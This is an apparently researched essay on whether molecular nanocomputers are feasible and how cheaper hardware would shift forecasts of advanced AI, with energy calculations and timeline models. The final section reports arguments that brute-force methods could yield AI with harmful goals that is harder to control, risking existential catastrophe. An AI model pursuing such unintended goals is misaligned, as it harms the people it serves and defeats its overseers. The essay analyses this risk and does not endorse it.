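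Drexler's gates can run below the Landauer limit because they erase no bits. The input rods stay in place until the output rod has returned, and the clock reverses each movement. Freitas gives the gates' energy loss as 1.3 × 10⁻²³ joules per cycle, about 220 times below the limit. Merkle (1989) had estimated a loss about 80 times higher in *Energy dissipation per gate operation of 10⁻²⁴ joules*. The registers do erase bits. If all 10,000 registers each erased a bit a billion times a second, they would have to release at least 29 nanowatts, and the million gates would add 13. Together that is 42 of the processor's 60 nanowatts, so Freitas's figures are reasonably consistent.

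Reversible computing avoids erasure by using gates whose inputs can be worked out from their outputs. A Fredkin gate, for example, swaps two bits if a third bit is 1, and passing the results through the gate again swaps them back. A reversible computer keeps all its intermediate results as it calculates, then copies the answer to blank memory and runs the calculation backwards. This returns its working memory to the starting state without erasing anything, but it takes about twice as many steps and requires extra memory.

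The computer would still lose energy to friction, but it would lose less if it ran more slowly. A joint that takes twice as long to make the same turn loses half as much energy. Merkle and colleagues estimate that a logic operation in their design would lose about 10⁻²⁶ joules if it took 10 nanoseconds and 10⁻²⁷ joules if it took 100. The slower machine would need ten times as many gates to do the same work in the same time, so reversible computing saves money only if hardware is cheap compared with electricity. Michael Frank, a computer scientist, projected in the early 2000s that by mid-century reversible nanocomputers would be thousands of times more cost-effective than conventional ones for most high-performance work.

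But friction in the joints is probably not the largest energy loss. Seet, Ouldridge and Doye (2022), in *Simulation of reversible molecular mechanical logic gates and circuits*, point out that the parts in earlier mechanical designs have to start and stop in every cycle. At practical speeds, their kinetic energy is much greater than kT, and springs can return only some of it. Even tiny cantilevers vibrating in a very high vacuum lose roughly 0.06% to 0.6% of their energy in each cycle, and Seet and colleagues expect logic gates to lose a larger fraction.

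For the molecular lock, Merkle and colleagues assume a moving mass of 9 × 10⁻²² kilograms and a top speed of 6.3 metres a second, which gives a kinetic energy of 1.8 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, about four times kT. If the lock lost a thousandth of this energy per radian, it would lose 1.1 × 10⁻²² joules per cycle, more than 4,000 times the estimated friction loss. This is still 26 times below the Landauer limit, but a loss of a fortieth per radian would reach the limit. The design's energy advantage over an ideal conventional computer could therefore be much smaller than it would be if friction were the only loss, or zero.

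Seet and colleagues propose much lighter gates. Thermal motion jostles them from one stable position to the next, while a rotating electric field drives them in the right direction. In simulations at up to 2.87 billion cycles a second, the gates came close to losing no energy. Gates connected directly to each other made too many errors, so the team added signal boosters and more than one driving field, and simulated a circuit that adds two one-bit numbers. The simulated parts are rigid groups of beads rather than real molecules, and chemists can't yet make anything like them efficiently.

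### Anissimov's figures

Anissimov estimated that surpassing a human brain would take 10¹⁷ operations a second. He wrote that even a primitive nanocomputer could provide this while fitting in his shirt pocket and using 10 watts. He estimated that surpassing all of humanity would take 10²⁷ operations a second, which a building-sized nanocomputer could provide using 100 gigawatts. Both computers would perform 10¹⁶ operations per joule.

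This is the efficiency of Drexler's rod logic design, which *Nanomedicine, Volume I* puts at about 10¹⁶ instructions per joule. The pocket computer would need 100 million of Drexler's processors, which together would weigh about 10 micrograms and take up a small fraction of the volume of a grain of sand. Packed that densely, they would produce about a trillion watts of heat per cubic metre, so most of the pocket computer would probably be cooling equipment.

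The table compares these figures with Nvidia's H100 chip, which performs up to 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP per joule.

| | What counts as one operation | Joules per operation | Power for 10¹⁷ a second | Power for 10²⁷ a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | One 16-bit FLOP | 7 × 10⁻¹³ | 71 kilowatts | 710 terawatts |
| Nanocomputer, 2004 estimate | Not specified | 10⁻¹⁶ | 10 watts | 100 gigawatts |
| Rod-logic processor | One instruction | 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 6 watts | 60 gigawatts |
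| Landauer limit at 300 K | Erasing one bit | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ | 0.3 milliwatts | 2.9 megawatts |

At face value, the nanocomputer is about 7,000 times as efficient as an H100. If chip efficiency kept improving by 40% a year, closing that gap would take about 26 years.

The comparison is rough because an instruction is not the same as a FLOP. An instruction might add two whole numbers or move a number between registers. Freitas treats a billion instructions a second as about a gigaflop (a billion FLOP a second), which assumes that the processor can do one FLOP per instruction. A simple processor without circuits for decimal numbers might need 10 to 100 instructions per FLOP, which would reduce the nanocomputer's advantage over the H100 to between 70-fold and 700-fold.

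Anissimov's figures don't conflict with the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, because the energy he allows for one operation could erase about 35,000 bits at that limit. Reaching them may not require mechanical parts. Seet and colleagues cite an estimate that an ordinary transistor needs at least 100 kT to switch. If a 16-bit FLOP took 1,000 switches, electronics could in principle reach about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule, a quarter of Anissimov's figure. Real chips would fall well short because they also use energy to move data.

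Ordinary chips have already reached the lower of Anissimov's two thresholds. About 100 H100s can do 10¹⁷ FLOP a second, and many companies can afford that many. They need a room and 71 kilowatts, but an AI developer doesn't need a pocket-sized computer. The higher threshold, 10²⁷ FLOP a second, is still far away. All the AI chips sold by the end of 2025, equivalent to about 20 million H100s, could together do roughly 2 × 10²² FLOP a second, or one 50,000th of that. Enough H100s to reach it would use more than 30 times as much power as humanity uses in total.

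### Could anyone build one?

The best-known objection came from Richard Smalley, a chemist who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the carbon molecule C₆₀. In *Scientific American* in 2001, he argued that a machine would have to control many atoms at once to steer a chemical reaction. He said its fingers would be made of atoms, so they would be too thick to all fit in the space where the reaction happens. They would also be too sticky, because an atom that bonded to a finger might not come off.

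Drexler replied that his machines would have no such fingers, and would instead bring reactive molecules together in the right position and let them react, as ribosomes do when they build proteins in living cells. Ribosomes are strong evidence that molecular machines can assemble products with atomic precision. But they work in water and make flexible chains out of a small set of building blocks, so they are much weaker evidence that a machine could build stiff, diamond-like parts in a vacuum.

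In *A Matter of Size* (2006), a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could reliably predict the proposed machines' speed, error rate or range of products, and it recommended experiments.

Computational chemists have since found that stickiness is a difficulty. In *Theoretical Analysis of Diamond Mechanosynthesis. Part II* (2004), Mann, Peng, Freitas and Merkle simulated a tool that carries a pair of carbon atoms, presses them onto a diamond surface and pulls away. The tool pulled the carbon off again in four of five attempts when its tip contained germanium atoms, and failed every time when it contained silicon atoms. Two tools would also bond together if their tips met. A later, more detailed simulation found that the germanium tool worked reliably, so the prediction depends heavily on the calculation method.

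Philip Moriarty, an experimental physicist at the University of Nottingham, had criticised Drexler's proposals before he agreed to test some of them with Freitas and Merkle. His group gave up on diamond after ten months because the atoms on its surface were so hard to image that the team could not have confirmed whether a pair of carbon atoms had landed in the right place. They switched to silicon and used the tip of a microscope probe to flip atoms between two positions. This is a mechanical switch on the scale Drexler had in mind, but operating one takes a laboratory full of equipment.

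Other experiments have demonstrated individual steps. Freitas describes an abacus that James Gimzewski and colleagues at IBM made in 1996. Its beads were C₆₀ molecules, which they pushed along ridges in a copper surface with a microscope probe. The same year, another group built a mechanical latch about 50 nanometres across and switched it back and forth. Nobody has connected such parts into a working processor.

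The failure with diamond is stronger evidence against one way of building these machines than against the idea as a whole. Drexler's 1981 route started with proteins. Drexler (2015) proposed making the first machines from large self-assembling molecules, with moving parts 50 to 100 nanometres in size. The machines would work in liquid and activate chosen spots on a product, where passing building blocks would attach. Foresight Institute's *Molecular Manufacturing Architectures Report* (2023), which came from a workshop, proposes several designs, including a molecular printer that would position blocks one at a time. Researchers are still discussing what kind of machine to build more than 40 years after Drexler's first paper.

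### Nanoscale processors that exist

Researchers have built working processors from nanoscale materials, but these are electronic and do not use Drexler's method of manufacturing. In *Modern microprocessor built from complementary carbon nanotube transistors* (2019), Gage Hills, Max Shulaker and colleagues at MIT described a 16-bit processor with more than 14,000 carbon-nanotube transistors. The nanotubes in this processor carry current, whereas Merkle and colleagues would use them as stiff bars. The MIT team deposited large numbers of tubes on a wafer and used circuit designs that tolerate some defective ones, so they did not need to position individual atoms.

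In 2024, a group at Peking University reported a nanotube chip for neural networks, with 3,000 transistors and two-bit arithmetic. The group estimated from simulations that an eight-bit version could do about 10¹² operations per joule. An H100 already does slightly more operations per joule, using numbers longer than eight bits.

Other groups make transistors from sheets of material only a few atoms thick. This makes it easier to switch the current off completely, which is difficult in very small silicon transistors. *A RISC-V 32-bit microprocessor based on two-dimensional semiconductors* (2025) describes a processor built at Fudan University with 5,900 transistors made of molybdenum disulphide. In the same year, a team at Pennsylvania State University used two such materials to build a simpler computer that ran at up to 25,000 cycles a second. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, by comparison, have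 208 billion transistors and run at more than a billion cycles a second. Engineers can now make whole circuits from the new materials, but these circuits are far from competing with silicon.

Reversible chips use ordinary silicon, so they need no new kind of factory. A normal chip charges its wires from a fixed voltage and then drains them, losing the stored energy each time. A reversible chip raises and lowers the voltage gradually and returns part of the energy to a circuit that stores it for the next cycle. Vaire Computing, a London company, reported in 2025 that it had recovered energy from an arithmetic circuit in this way. The losses are still far above the Landauer limit.

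In DNA computing, strands of DNA displace one another from pairs, and the strands that are free at the end represent the answer. *Supervised learning in DNA neural networks* (Cherry and Qian, 2025) reports that a mixture of DNA strands could learn to sort 100-bit patterns derived from handwritten digits. But the strands have to drift through liquid until they meet, and the reactions take hours. Seet and colleagues give this reliance on diffusion as one reason DNA gates tend to be very slow. DNA circuits may be useful inside cells or for medical tests, but they are far from being able to run a network with billions of weights.

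### When nanocomputers might arrive

Ben Snodin, a researcher with a relevant doctorate, has published some of the few explicit estimates. His *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area* (2022) considers "advanced nanotechnology", which includes atomically precise manufacturing and other methods that could do as much. The technology would have to make complex, high-performance products for about $1,000 a kilogram or less. At $1,000 a kilogram, the processors in Anissimov's pocket computer would cost a thousandth of a cent, and the electricity to run them for an hour would cost about a hundred times as much.

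Snodin thinks there is a 20–70% chance that atomically precise manufacturing is possible at all. If it is, his median arrival date is 2110. He warns that these numbers are unstable and largely made up. He also guesses that researchers covered perhaps 10% of the distance to the technology in the previous 35 years. At that rate, the rest would take more than 300 years, so a median of 2110 requires much faster progress. He estimates that $10 million to $100 million a year goes into reasonably well-directed work, mostly at the American company Zyvex and at a project of the Canadian Bank Note Company. The Canadian company's affiliate CBN Nano Technologies (2017) has sought a patent on mechanical computing.

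Snodin estimates a 4–5% chance that advanced nanotechnology arrives by 2040, which is the sum of two cases. He gives a 1–2% chance that it arrives by then without transformative AI before it, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He gives about a 3% chance that it arrives after transformative AI. To get that figure, he multiplies a 16% chance of transformative AI by 2040, a 50% chance that advanced nanotechnology is possible, and a 40% chance that AI would then lead to it before 2040.

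Most of that total therefore comes from cases in which nanocomputers could not have brought transformative AI forward, because it had already arrived. The imbalance grows if AI arrives sooner. Someone who puts the chance of transformative AI by 2040 at 50% and keeps Snodin's other numbers would get 10% for nanotechnology that follows it. The chance that nanotechnology comes first would probably fall below 1–2%, since AI would have more opportunities to arrive before it.

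## How cheaper computing brings advanced AI forward

Better computers bring AI forward only if extra hardware can make up for things that programmers don't yet know how to do. Katja Grace, a co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, sketched this tradeoff for the board game Go in *Superintelligence 27*, using indifference curves. Her graph plots the amount of hardware against the quality of the software. Each curve joins the combinations that play equally well, so a crude program on a huge computer can share a curve with a clever program on a small one.

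Human-level AI would be another curve, much further out. The best hardware and software available in a given year are a point on the graph, and human-level AI arrives when that point reaches the curve. Faster hardware progress moves the point more quickly along the hardware axis, so it reaches the curve earlier, with worse software than would otherwise be needed.

How much earlier cheaper computing brings advanced AI depends on how well hardware can substitute for better software. If ten times the hardware always makes up for software that is ten times less efficient, the contributions of hardware and software multiply, which is the assumption behind effective compute. But if human-level AI needs a particular idea, no amount of hardware is enough for software that lacks it.

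In chess, better software can substitute for faster hardware, within limits. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, the forum writer hippke found that the modern program Stockfish can play on a 1994 personal-computer chip as well as the supercomputer Deep Blue did when it beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. The better software was worth about a hundredfold gain in compute, or ten years of hardware progress. Chess programs that use neural networks work less well on slow chips, so software designed for large computers may perform poorly on small ones.

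AI Impacts' *Hardware, software and AI* lists other ways the curves might mislead. For example, performance may depend heavily on training data, or the curves may differ too much between problems to be useful. The group suggested asking a modern researcher to solve an old problem on a 1980s computer, and asking students who know only 1980s methods to use modern machines. It found that hardly anyone had studied the question. Most of the forecasts below assume some version of the trade and then estimate how much computing AI needs.

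### Matching the brain

The oldest of these methods predicts that AI will arrive at about the time computers match the brain's processing power. Moravec (1998) estimated that doing the work of the retina takes about a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he put its power at 10¹⁴ instructions a second. Bostrom (1998) used that figure as his lower bound. For his upper bound, he multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 connections each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal, which gives roughly 10¹⁷.

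In this method, the date depends almost entirely on hardware. Bostrom's upper bound is a thousand times his lower bound, a gap of ten doublings, which would take 10 to 15 years if computers double in speed every 12 to 18 months. He therefore expected the hardware to arrive between 2004 and 2008 at the lower bound and between 2015 and 2024 at the upper bound.

Grace (2015) compared Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power with the price of computing. She found that an hour of brain-equivalent hardware cost about $3 and that, since about 2009, it had been cheaper than a person paid $100 an hour. She concluded that the robot revolution should already have begun if Moravec was right about the brain and hardware mattered much more than software. The brain estimate is also uncertain. AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) gave a 30% chance that hardware had already matched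 the brain at a similar running cost, a 45% chance that it would by 2040 and a 25% chance that it would take longer.

These estimates covered the computing power needed to run an AI but left out the computation needed to train one. At 10¹⁴ operations a second, a computer would need about 160,000 years to train Grok 4. Someone who owned a computer in 2009 that matched Moravec's estimate of the human brain's computing power could not have used it to produce a modern AI system.

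The dates have nevertheless held up fairly well. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others at the AI Futures Project, calls the method's track record surprisingly good. It notes that in about 2000 the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the AI researcher Shane Legg each predicted that human-level AI would arrive in the late 2020s. It also says that Moravec predicted in 1988 that it would arrive in 2010. That is a harsh reading, because in *Mind Children* Moravec expected a humanlike computer to cost $10 million before 2010 and $1,000 by 2030, and put human-level machines about 40 years away. If human-level AI arrives around 2030, these early forecasters will have been right about the date even though they left out most of the computing it took.

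### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, was about when a developer could afford to train a single model whose copies would amount to transformative AI (TAI). Nobody knew how much compute that would take, so she used several comparisons with biology, called anchors, to estimate it.

The main methods for estimating how much computing it would take to train advanced AI start from the brain's computing speed. They assume the model needs a similar speed and about as many weights as neural networks of that speed usually have, then estimate how much experience it needs in training. That depends on the "effective horizon", roughly how much data it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. A model that predicts words gets feedback almost immediately. One that learns to run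 a company might wait months to find out whether a decision was good, so each lesson takes far more computing.

Epoch AI's guide to the report gives the size and weight of each anchor, assuming 2020 algorithms.

| Anchor | Typical training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A human brain's computing from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of seconds to minutes | 10³² | 15% |
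| Brain-like speed, with as many weights as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of minutes to days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of weeks to decades | 10³⁷ | 20% |

Another 10% went to an anchor based on evolution, and the last 10% to the possibility that every anchor was too low.

Progress in hardware lowers the price of this compute. Cotra assumed that the price would halve every 2.5 years and level off after falling a millionfold. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest economy's output, and that algorithms would double in efficiency every two to three years. Her model gave an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030 and a 47% chance before 2050.

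Those dates now look too late to most forecasters. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, Cotra's large error was about algorithms, not hardware. She expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, but they have improved by about 200% a year. Her forecasts of chip prices and spending were both close.

Cotra relied mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the compute needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. She chose a slower rate because researchers can aim directly at a simple benchmark but not at a transformative model that nobody has trained. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, so her adjustment went in the wrong direction. She had warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of her model.

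Other critics had worried more about the anchors. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* objected that they spread the compute requirement over more than 20 orders of magnitude, too wide a range to be much use in estimating the date. But fast growth in effective compute narrows the uncertainty about the date. A tenfold higher requirement adds about two and a half years at the rates Cotra assumed, but only ten months if effective compute grows 15-fold a year.

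If algorithms have improved threefold a year, the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP used to train Grok 4 in 2025 was equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That is roughly 12 times the first anchor in the table, which was probably too low, since there has been no new industrial revolution. At 15-fold growth a year, training runs would reach the second anchor about two and a half years after Grok 4, the anchor for horizons of minutes to days after four and a half years, and the one for the longest horizon after nearly seven. Cotra's framework can therefore give dates around 2030 with its anchors unchanged.

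### How many years a hardware gain saves

Suppose today's largest training run falls short of what advanced AI needs by a factor R in effective compute, and that effective compute grows G-fold a year. The gap closes after t years, when Gᵗ = R, so t = ln R / ln G. Now suppose that chips suddenly give F times as much computing per dollar. If developers keep spending the same amount, the gap shrinks to R/F and the wait becomes (ln R − ln F) / ln G. The gain has saved

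ln F / ln G years.

This holds as long as the gap is larger than the gain. Otherwise, the gain closes the gap at once, and the time saved is the entire wait.

The result does not depend on R. Two people can disagree by a factor of a million about how much compute AI needs, and therefore about when it will arrive, but still agree on how many years a hardware breakthrough would save.

An end to hardware progress differs because it slows growth in every later year. If hardware contributes a factor h to annual growth, losing it lengthens the wait from ln R / ln G to ln R / ln(G/h), so the delay is longer when the gap is larger.

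The table applies both formulas to four sets of growth rates. The first uses the recent rates for leading models, and the second assumes that developers stop raising their budgets. The third uses the rates assumed until 2029 in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. The fourth uses Cotra's rates for the years after 2025, with algorithmic efficiency doubling every 2.5 years. Hardware improves 1.4-fold a year in the first three cases and 1.32-fold in the fourth.

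| Case | Compute growth per year | Algorithmic growth per year | Effective compute growth (G) | Years saved by a 1,000-fold hardware gain | Years lost if hardware progress ends, for a gap of one million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising spending | 5 | 3 | 15 | 2.6 | 0.7 |
| Flat spending | 1.4 | 3 | 4.2 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| METR's rates | 2.6 | 5 | 13 | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| Cotra's rates | 1.87 | 1.32 | 2.5 | 7.7 | 6.8 |

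Chips improving 1.4-fold a year would take about 20 years to improve a thousandfold, yet a gain of that size would bring advanced AI forward by less than three years at the current pace. Spending and algorithms are increasing effective compute so quickly that they would soon provide the same gain. Measured on a log scale, hardware accounts for about an eighth of the growth in effective compute at the current pace, almost a quarter with flat spending and nearly a third at Cotra's rates.

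Once training runs stop getting longer and compute grows only 3.6-fold a year, a thousandfold gain would save 2.9 years in the first case.

Anissimov's nanocomputers would improve energy efficiency 7,000-fold. If they improved price-performance by the same factor, they would bring advanced AI forward by 3.3 years with rising spending and 6.2 years with flat spending. Based on Snodin's estimates, they are unlikely to arrive in time to have this effect.

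All these figures assume that developers can immediately buy the better chips in quantity, although factories would take years to replace the world's stock. They also assume that the other growth rates stay the same. If developers responded to cheaper chips by doubling their budgets, that would add only three months to the time saved in the first case. It would matter much more if cheaper chips also sped up algorithmic progress.

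### Forecasts with feedback

Cotra assumed that trends in algorithms and chip prices continue on their own. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy modeled these trends as depending partly on AI. His slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* include a feedback loop in which AI improves chips and cheaper compute leads to better AI.

Davidson's model divides hardware and software research into many tasks and estimates how much more effective compute AI needs to go from automating 20% of them to automating all of them. Cheaper chips allow larger training runs, more experiments and more copies of the AI doing research. Chip research has diminishing returns.

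According to Astral Codex Ten, the feedback moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* gives 2040 for Davidson's own settings. In 2025, John Crox replaced the model's growth rates with Epoch AI's measurements and got 2030. Astral Codex Ten reports that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it actually grew 10.7-fold. Most of the difference again came from algorithms.

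The AI Futures Project's model extrapolates METR's time horizon instead of using the comparison with the brain. The time horizon is the length of software task that an AI system can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The model then estimates how much effective compute would raise that horizon to the level of an "automated coder", an AI that could replace a leading AI company's whole programming staff. By the first quarter of 2026, Kokotajlo had moved his forecast for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

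The project has also published a breakdown of how its compute assumptions affect its forecast. In its December 2025 model, full automation of coding came about five years later than in its previous model. Slower projected growth in compute and staff accounted for about one of those years, and counting the compute that researchers need for experiments accounted for another.

Other assumptions can move the date much further. Thomas Kwa, who wrote METR's note, found that changing one parameter in the AI Futures model could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. This parameter determines whether each doubling of the time horizon gets easier as horizons get longer. Partly to avoid depending on it, Kwa built a simpler model with 8 parameters instead of 33.

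In Kwa's model, research output is

R = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ,

where L is human labour, f is the share of research tasks that AI has automated, C is compute, and α and ζ set how much labour and compute contribute. People work only on the tasks that remain, so automating half the tasks doubles the labour on the rest. Software efficiency S then improves at a rate proportional to R × S^(−β), where a larger β means that further improvements get harder to find more quickly. The automated share f rises with effective compute, C × S.

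Better hardware therefore brings advanced AI forward by allowing both larger models and more research. With values from the middle of Kwa's ranges, ten times the compute gives about five times the research output. His median date for automating 99% of AI research is 2032. That date depends most on how quickly software improvements get harder to make and on how much automation each gain in capability brings. Changing the balance between labour and compute hardly affects it, because both grow quickly.

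Kwa describes his parameter values as educated guesses and says he can't easily test the model on the past, since AI did little of this work before 2025. He also based his model on the AI Futures Project's, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the models were independent.

### If better algorithms need more compute

The table of years saved treats algorithmic progress as independent of hardware, but researchers need computers to find out which ideas work. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that this experimental compute is the only input that limits algorithmic progress. Their equation is

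dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ,

where A is the gain from better algorithms, E is experimental compute, λ is how much extra compute helps and β is how quickly ideas get harder to find. If E grows steadily, the growth rate of A soon settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. Halving the growth of compute therefore halves the growth of algorithms too.

This assumption makes hardware far more valuable. In the rising-spending case, the fivefold yearly growth in compute would also cause the threefold yearly growth in algorithms. A thousandfold gain in compute would therefore eventually equal all the progress made in the ln 1,000 / ln 5 = 4.3 years that compute normally takes to grow that much, compared with 2.6 years of progress if algorithms are independent.

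The difference is largest when spending is flat. Compute would then grow only 1.4-fold a year, so algorithms would improve only about 1.26-fold a year instead of threefold. A thousandfold hardware gain would save about 20 years, provided the remaining gap was large enough. If hardware progress also stopped, AI progress would gradually stop too.

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of their theory on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families of models. Models within each family differ in size but use nearly the same algorithms. The models' time horizons rose with training compute along roughly straight lines on logarithmic scales, and a single slope fitted both families fairly well, although the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models. This is evidence about what compute does when algorithms stay fixed, but not that compute produces better algorithms. Compute, money and the number of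 researchers have grown together, so their effects are hard to separate in the historical record.

The theory also assumes that time horizons grew at a constant rate from 2019 to 2025, doubling every seven months. But the AI Futures Project notes that the doubling time has been closer to four months since 2024. It suspects that growth sped up because companies were rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning, training in which a model tries tasks and gets rewards for success, and that they can't keep doing so at the same pace. If that is right, growth should slow again. If not, time horizons and total compute are less closely linked than the theory requires.

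Researchers probably contribute too. When Whitfill and colleagues added staff to the model and assumed that staff numbers kept growing at their past rate, halving compute growth cut the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small because compute still directly affects training. Kwa's middle values imply that ten times the compute would eventually make software about 11 times as efficient if labour and automation were held fixed. The value of a hardware gain is therefore probably greater than the simple formula suggests, though it would fall if AI systems could find better algorithms with few experiments.

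Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's 2025 forecasts of its own spending to estimate how slower compute growth might delay AI progress. In those forecasts, compute growth falls below its past trend from about 2028. AI systems would then reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029, and an 80% success rate seven years later than on the old trend. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after growth slows. Cheaper chips would shorten these delays by giving OpenAI more compute for the same money.

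### Data, time and missing ideas

More compute helps in training only if developers also have enough useful data. They usually increase a model's size and its training data in step, so with a thousand times as much compute, they would train a model about 32 times larger on about 32 times as much data. A developer that now uses 10 trillion tokens would need about 320 trillion, or would need to get more out of the data it has.

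Models can produce some of the extra data themselves, especially in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers. Lifland nevertheless set his median for the automated coder at mid-2032, later than the model's late 2030, partly because he thought data might run short. Epoch AI's *AI 2030*, by contrast, argues that data, chips, energy and investment can all keep growing at their present rates until 2030. But that forecast concerns existing trends, whereas a sudden thousandfold gain in hardware would require all the extra data at once.

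Cheaper chips also help much less when the result of one experiment determines what to try next. They let a company run a thousand experiments at the same time, but they don't make a single experiment finish a thousand times sooner. Kwa's formula allows for diminishing returns but has no upper limit, so infinite compute would produce infinite progress. The AI Futures Project considers this implausible and uses a formula with a limit. Kwa thinks that with infinite compute, researchers might need only days or weeks to build superintelligence. He expects the choice of formula to make little difference for the tenfold or hundredfold changes in compute that forecasts usually deal with.

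Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, makes a more basic objection. He argued in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) that making existing kinds of model larger won't be enough. He thinks machines need to learn how the world works, largely by observing it, and use that knowledge to plan. If he is right and the hardware is ready before the missing ideas are, better chips would save time only if they helped someone find those ideas sooner.

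Epoch AI's guide to Cotra's report points out that researchers had proposed many of the methods behind modern AI decades before they worked well. The methods became competitive only once people could afford enough compute to run them. A field like this can seem to outsiders to need a new idea when it needs more hardware.

Yudkowsky also expected new ideas to matter more than Cotra's trends, but he thought they would make AI arrive sooner than she predicted. According to Astral Codex Ten, methods have not shifted in this way so far, and progress since 2020 has come mostly from more compute and steady improvements in efficiency. Kokotajlo has been unimpressed by most claims about the limits of current methods, since AI systems have overcome so many supposed limits in the past ten years. He takes two seriously: current systems don't keep learning from experience as people do, and they need far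 more data. He isn't sure that either would prevent them from automating AI research.

Hardware would matter more if these problems took a long time to solve. The forecaster Ege Erdil told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he expects it will take until about 2045 for AI to be able to do everything a remote worker does. Spending can't keep multiplying every year until then, because it would exceed the size of the world economy. If the amount of computing a dollar buys grew 1.4-fold a year, it would be about 600 times as large in 2045 as it is now.

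## Whether cheap computing favours brute force over safe design

The writers who worried about cheap computing in the 2000s thought it would change how people build AI as well as when. Anissimov expected designers with nanocomputers to skip the hardest part of the job, working out how a mind should be put together, and instead have the machine try enormous numbers of AI designs and keep what worked. He called this search inherently unguided and thought it would probably produce an AI without the complex goals that people would recognise as benevolent, or even as coherent. He also graphed the risk of creating AI against the computing power available and the average IQ of the programming team.

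The AI researcher Steve Omohundro drew a similar link between nanotechnology and AI in a talk published by his company, Self-Aware Systems (2007). He said that if productive nanotechnology came first, it would give people machines fast enough to reach AI by brute force.

Yudkowsky (2008) made the best-known version of this argument in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He wrote in section 12 that any technology that adds computing power lowers the minimum sophistication needed to develop AI but does not help at all with "Friendly AI", his name for AI that stays benevolent while it improves itself. He considered such technology a net negative. He also joked that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months.

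Bostrom was more cautious in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014). He wrote that faster computers reduce the skill needed to program a "seed AI", an early system that can improve itself. They might also encourage brute-force methods such as genetic algorithms over methods that require deep understanding. He concluded that if brute-force methods produce less precise designs that are harder to control, faster computers increase the risk of an existential catastrophe, one that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's future.

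Together, Anissimov, Yudkowsky and Bostrom give an argument with four premises:

1. More computing power lets developers build advanced AI with less understanding.
2. Developers who can manage with less understanding will often do so.
3. If developers understand an AI poorly, they are more likely to give it harmful goals without noticing.
4. More computing power helps developers make AI capable much more than it helps them make AI safe.

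Yudkowsky wrote only about the minimum understanding that AI requires. A lower minimum lets less skilled teams succeed, but skilled teams can buy the same chips and still take care. The argument needs a reason for developers to choose methods they don't understand, such as that these methods work sooner or cost less. On the other hand, Yudkowsky claimed more about safety than he needed to, because cheap computing could still make AI more dangerous if it helped safety a little and capability a lot.

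The "brute force" Anissimov had in mind was a search like natural selection. Developers have since used their computing power mainly to train larger neural networks on more data, which can also be called brute force.

### Replaying evolution

A genetic algorithm starts with a population of programs, which may be random. The computer tests each one, discards those with low scores, copies the rest with small random changes, and repeats this for many generations. The programmer has to write the test but doesn't need to know how a good program would work. Natural selection produced human intelligence in roughly this way, so a computer could in principle do the same.

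Cotra estimated how much computing that would take in her report on biological anchors. She put the combined computing speed of all nervous systems alive at a typical moment at about 10²⁵ FLOP/s. Animals have had nervous systems for somewhat under a billion years, or on the order of 10¹⁶ seconds. Multiplying the two gives an evolution anchor of about 10⁴¹ FLOP.

The largest nanocomputer that Anissimov imagined would do 10²⁷ operations a second, or about 3 × 10³⁴ a year. If each operation counts as one FLOP, the machine would need 3 million years to reach the evolution anchor. Reaching it in one year would take 3 million of these machines. At 100 gigawatts each, they would use almost twice the power that the Earth receives in sunlight.

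In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom also estimated that a computer would need between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s to replay evolution in a year. Even at his lowest figure, Anissimov's machine would take 10,000 years. The table compares these searches with training a neural network the size of a human brain, using Cotra's estimates, which depend on how long it takes for the network to get feedback on its performance.

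| Way of producing the AI | FLOP | Time at 10²⁷ FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Training run the size of Grok 4's | 5 × 10²⁶ | Half a second |
| Brain-sized network, feedback in seconds to minutes | 10³² | 28 hours |
| Brain-sized network, feedback in minutes to days | 3 × 10³⁴ | About a year |
| Brain-sized network, feedback in weeks to decades | 10³⁷ | 320 years |
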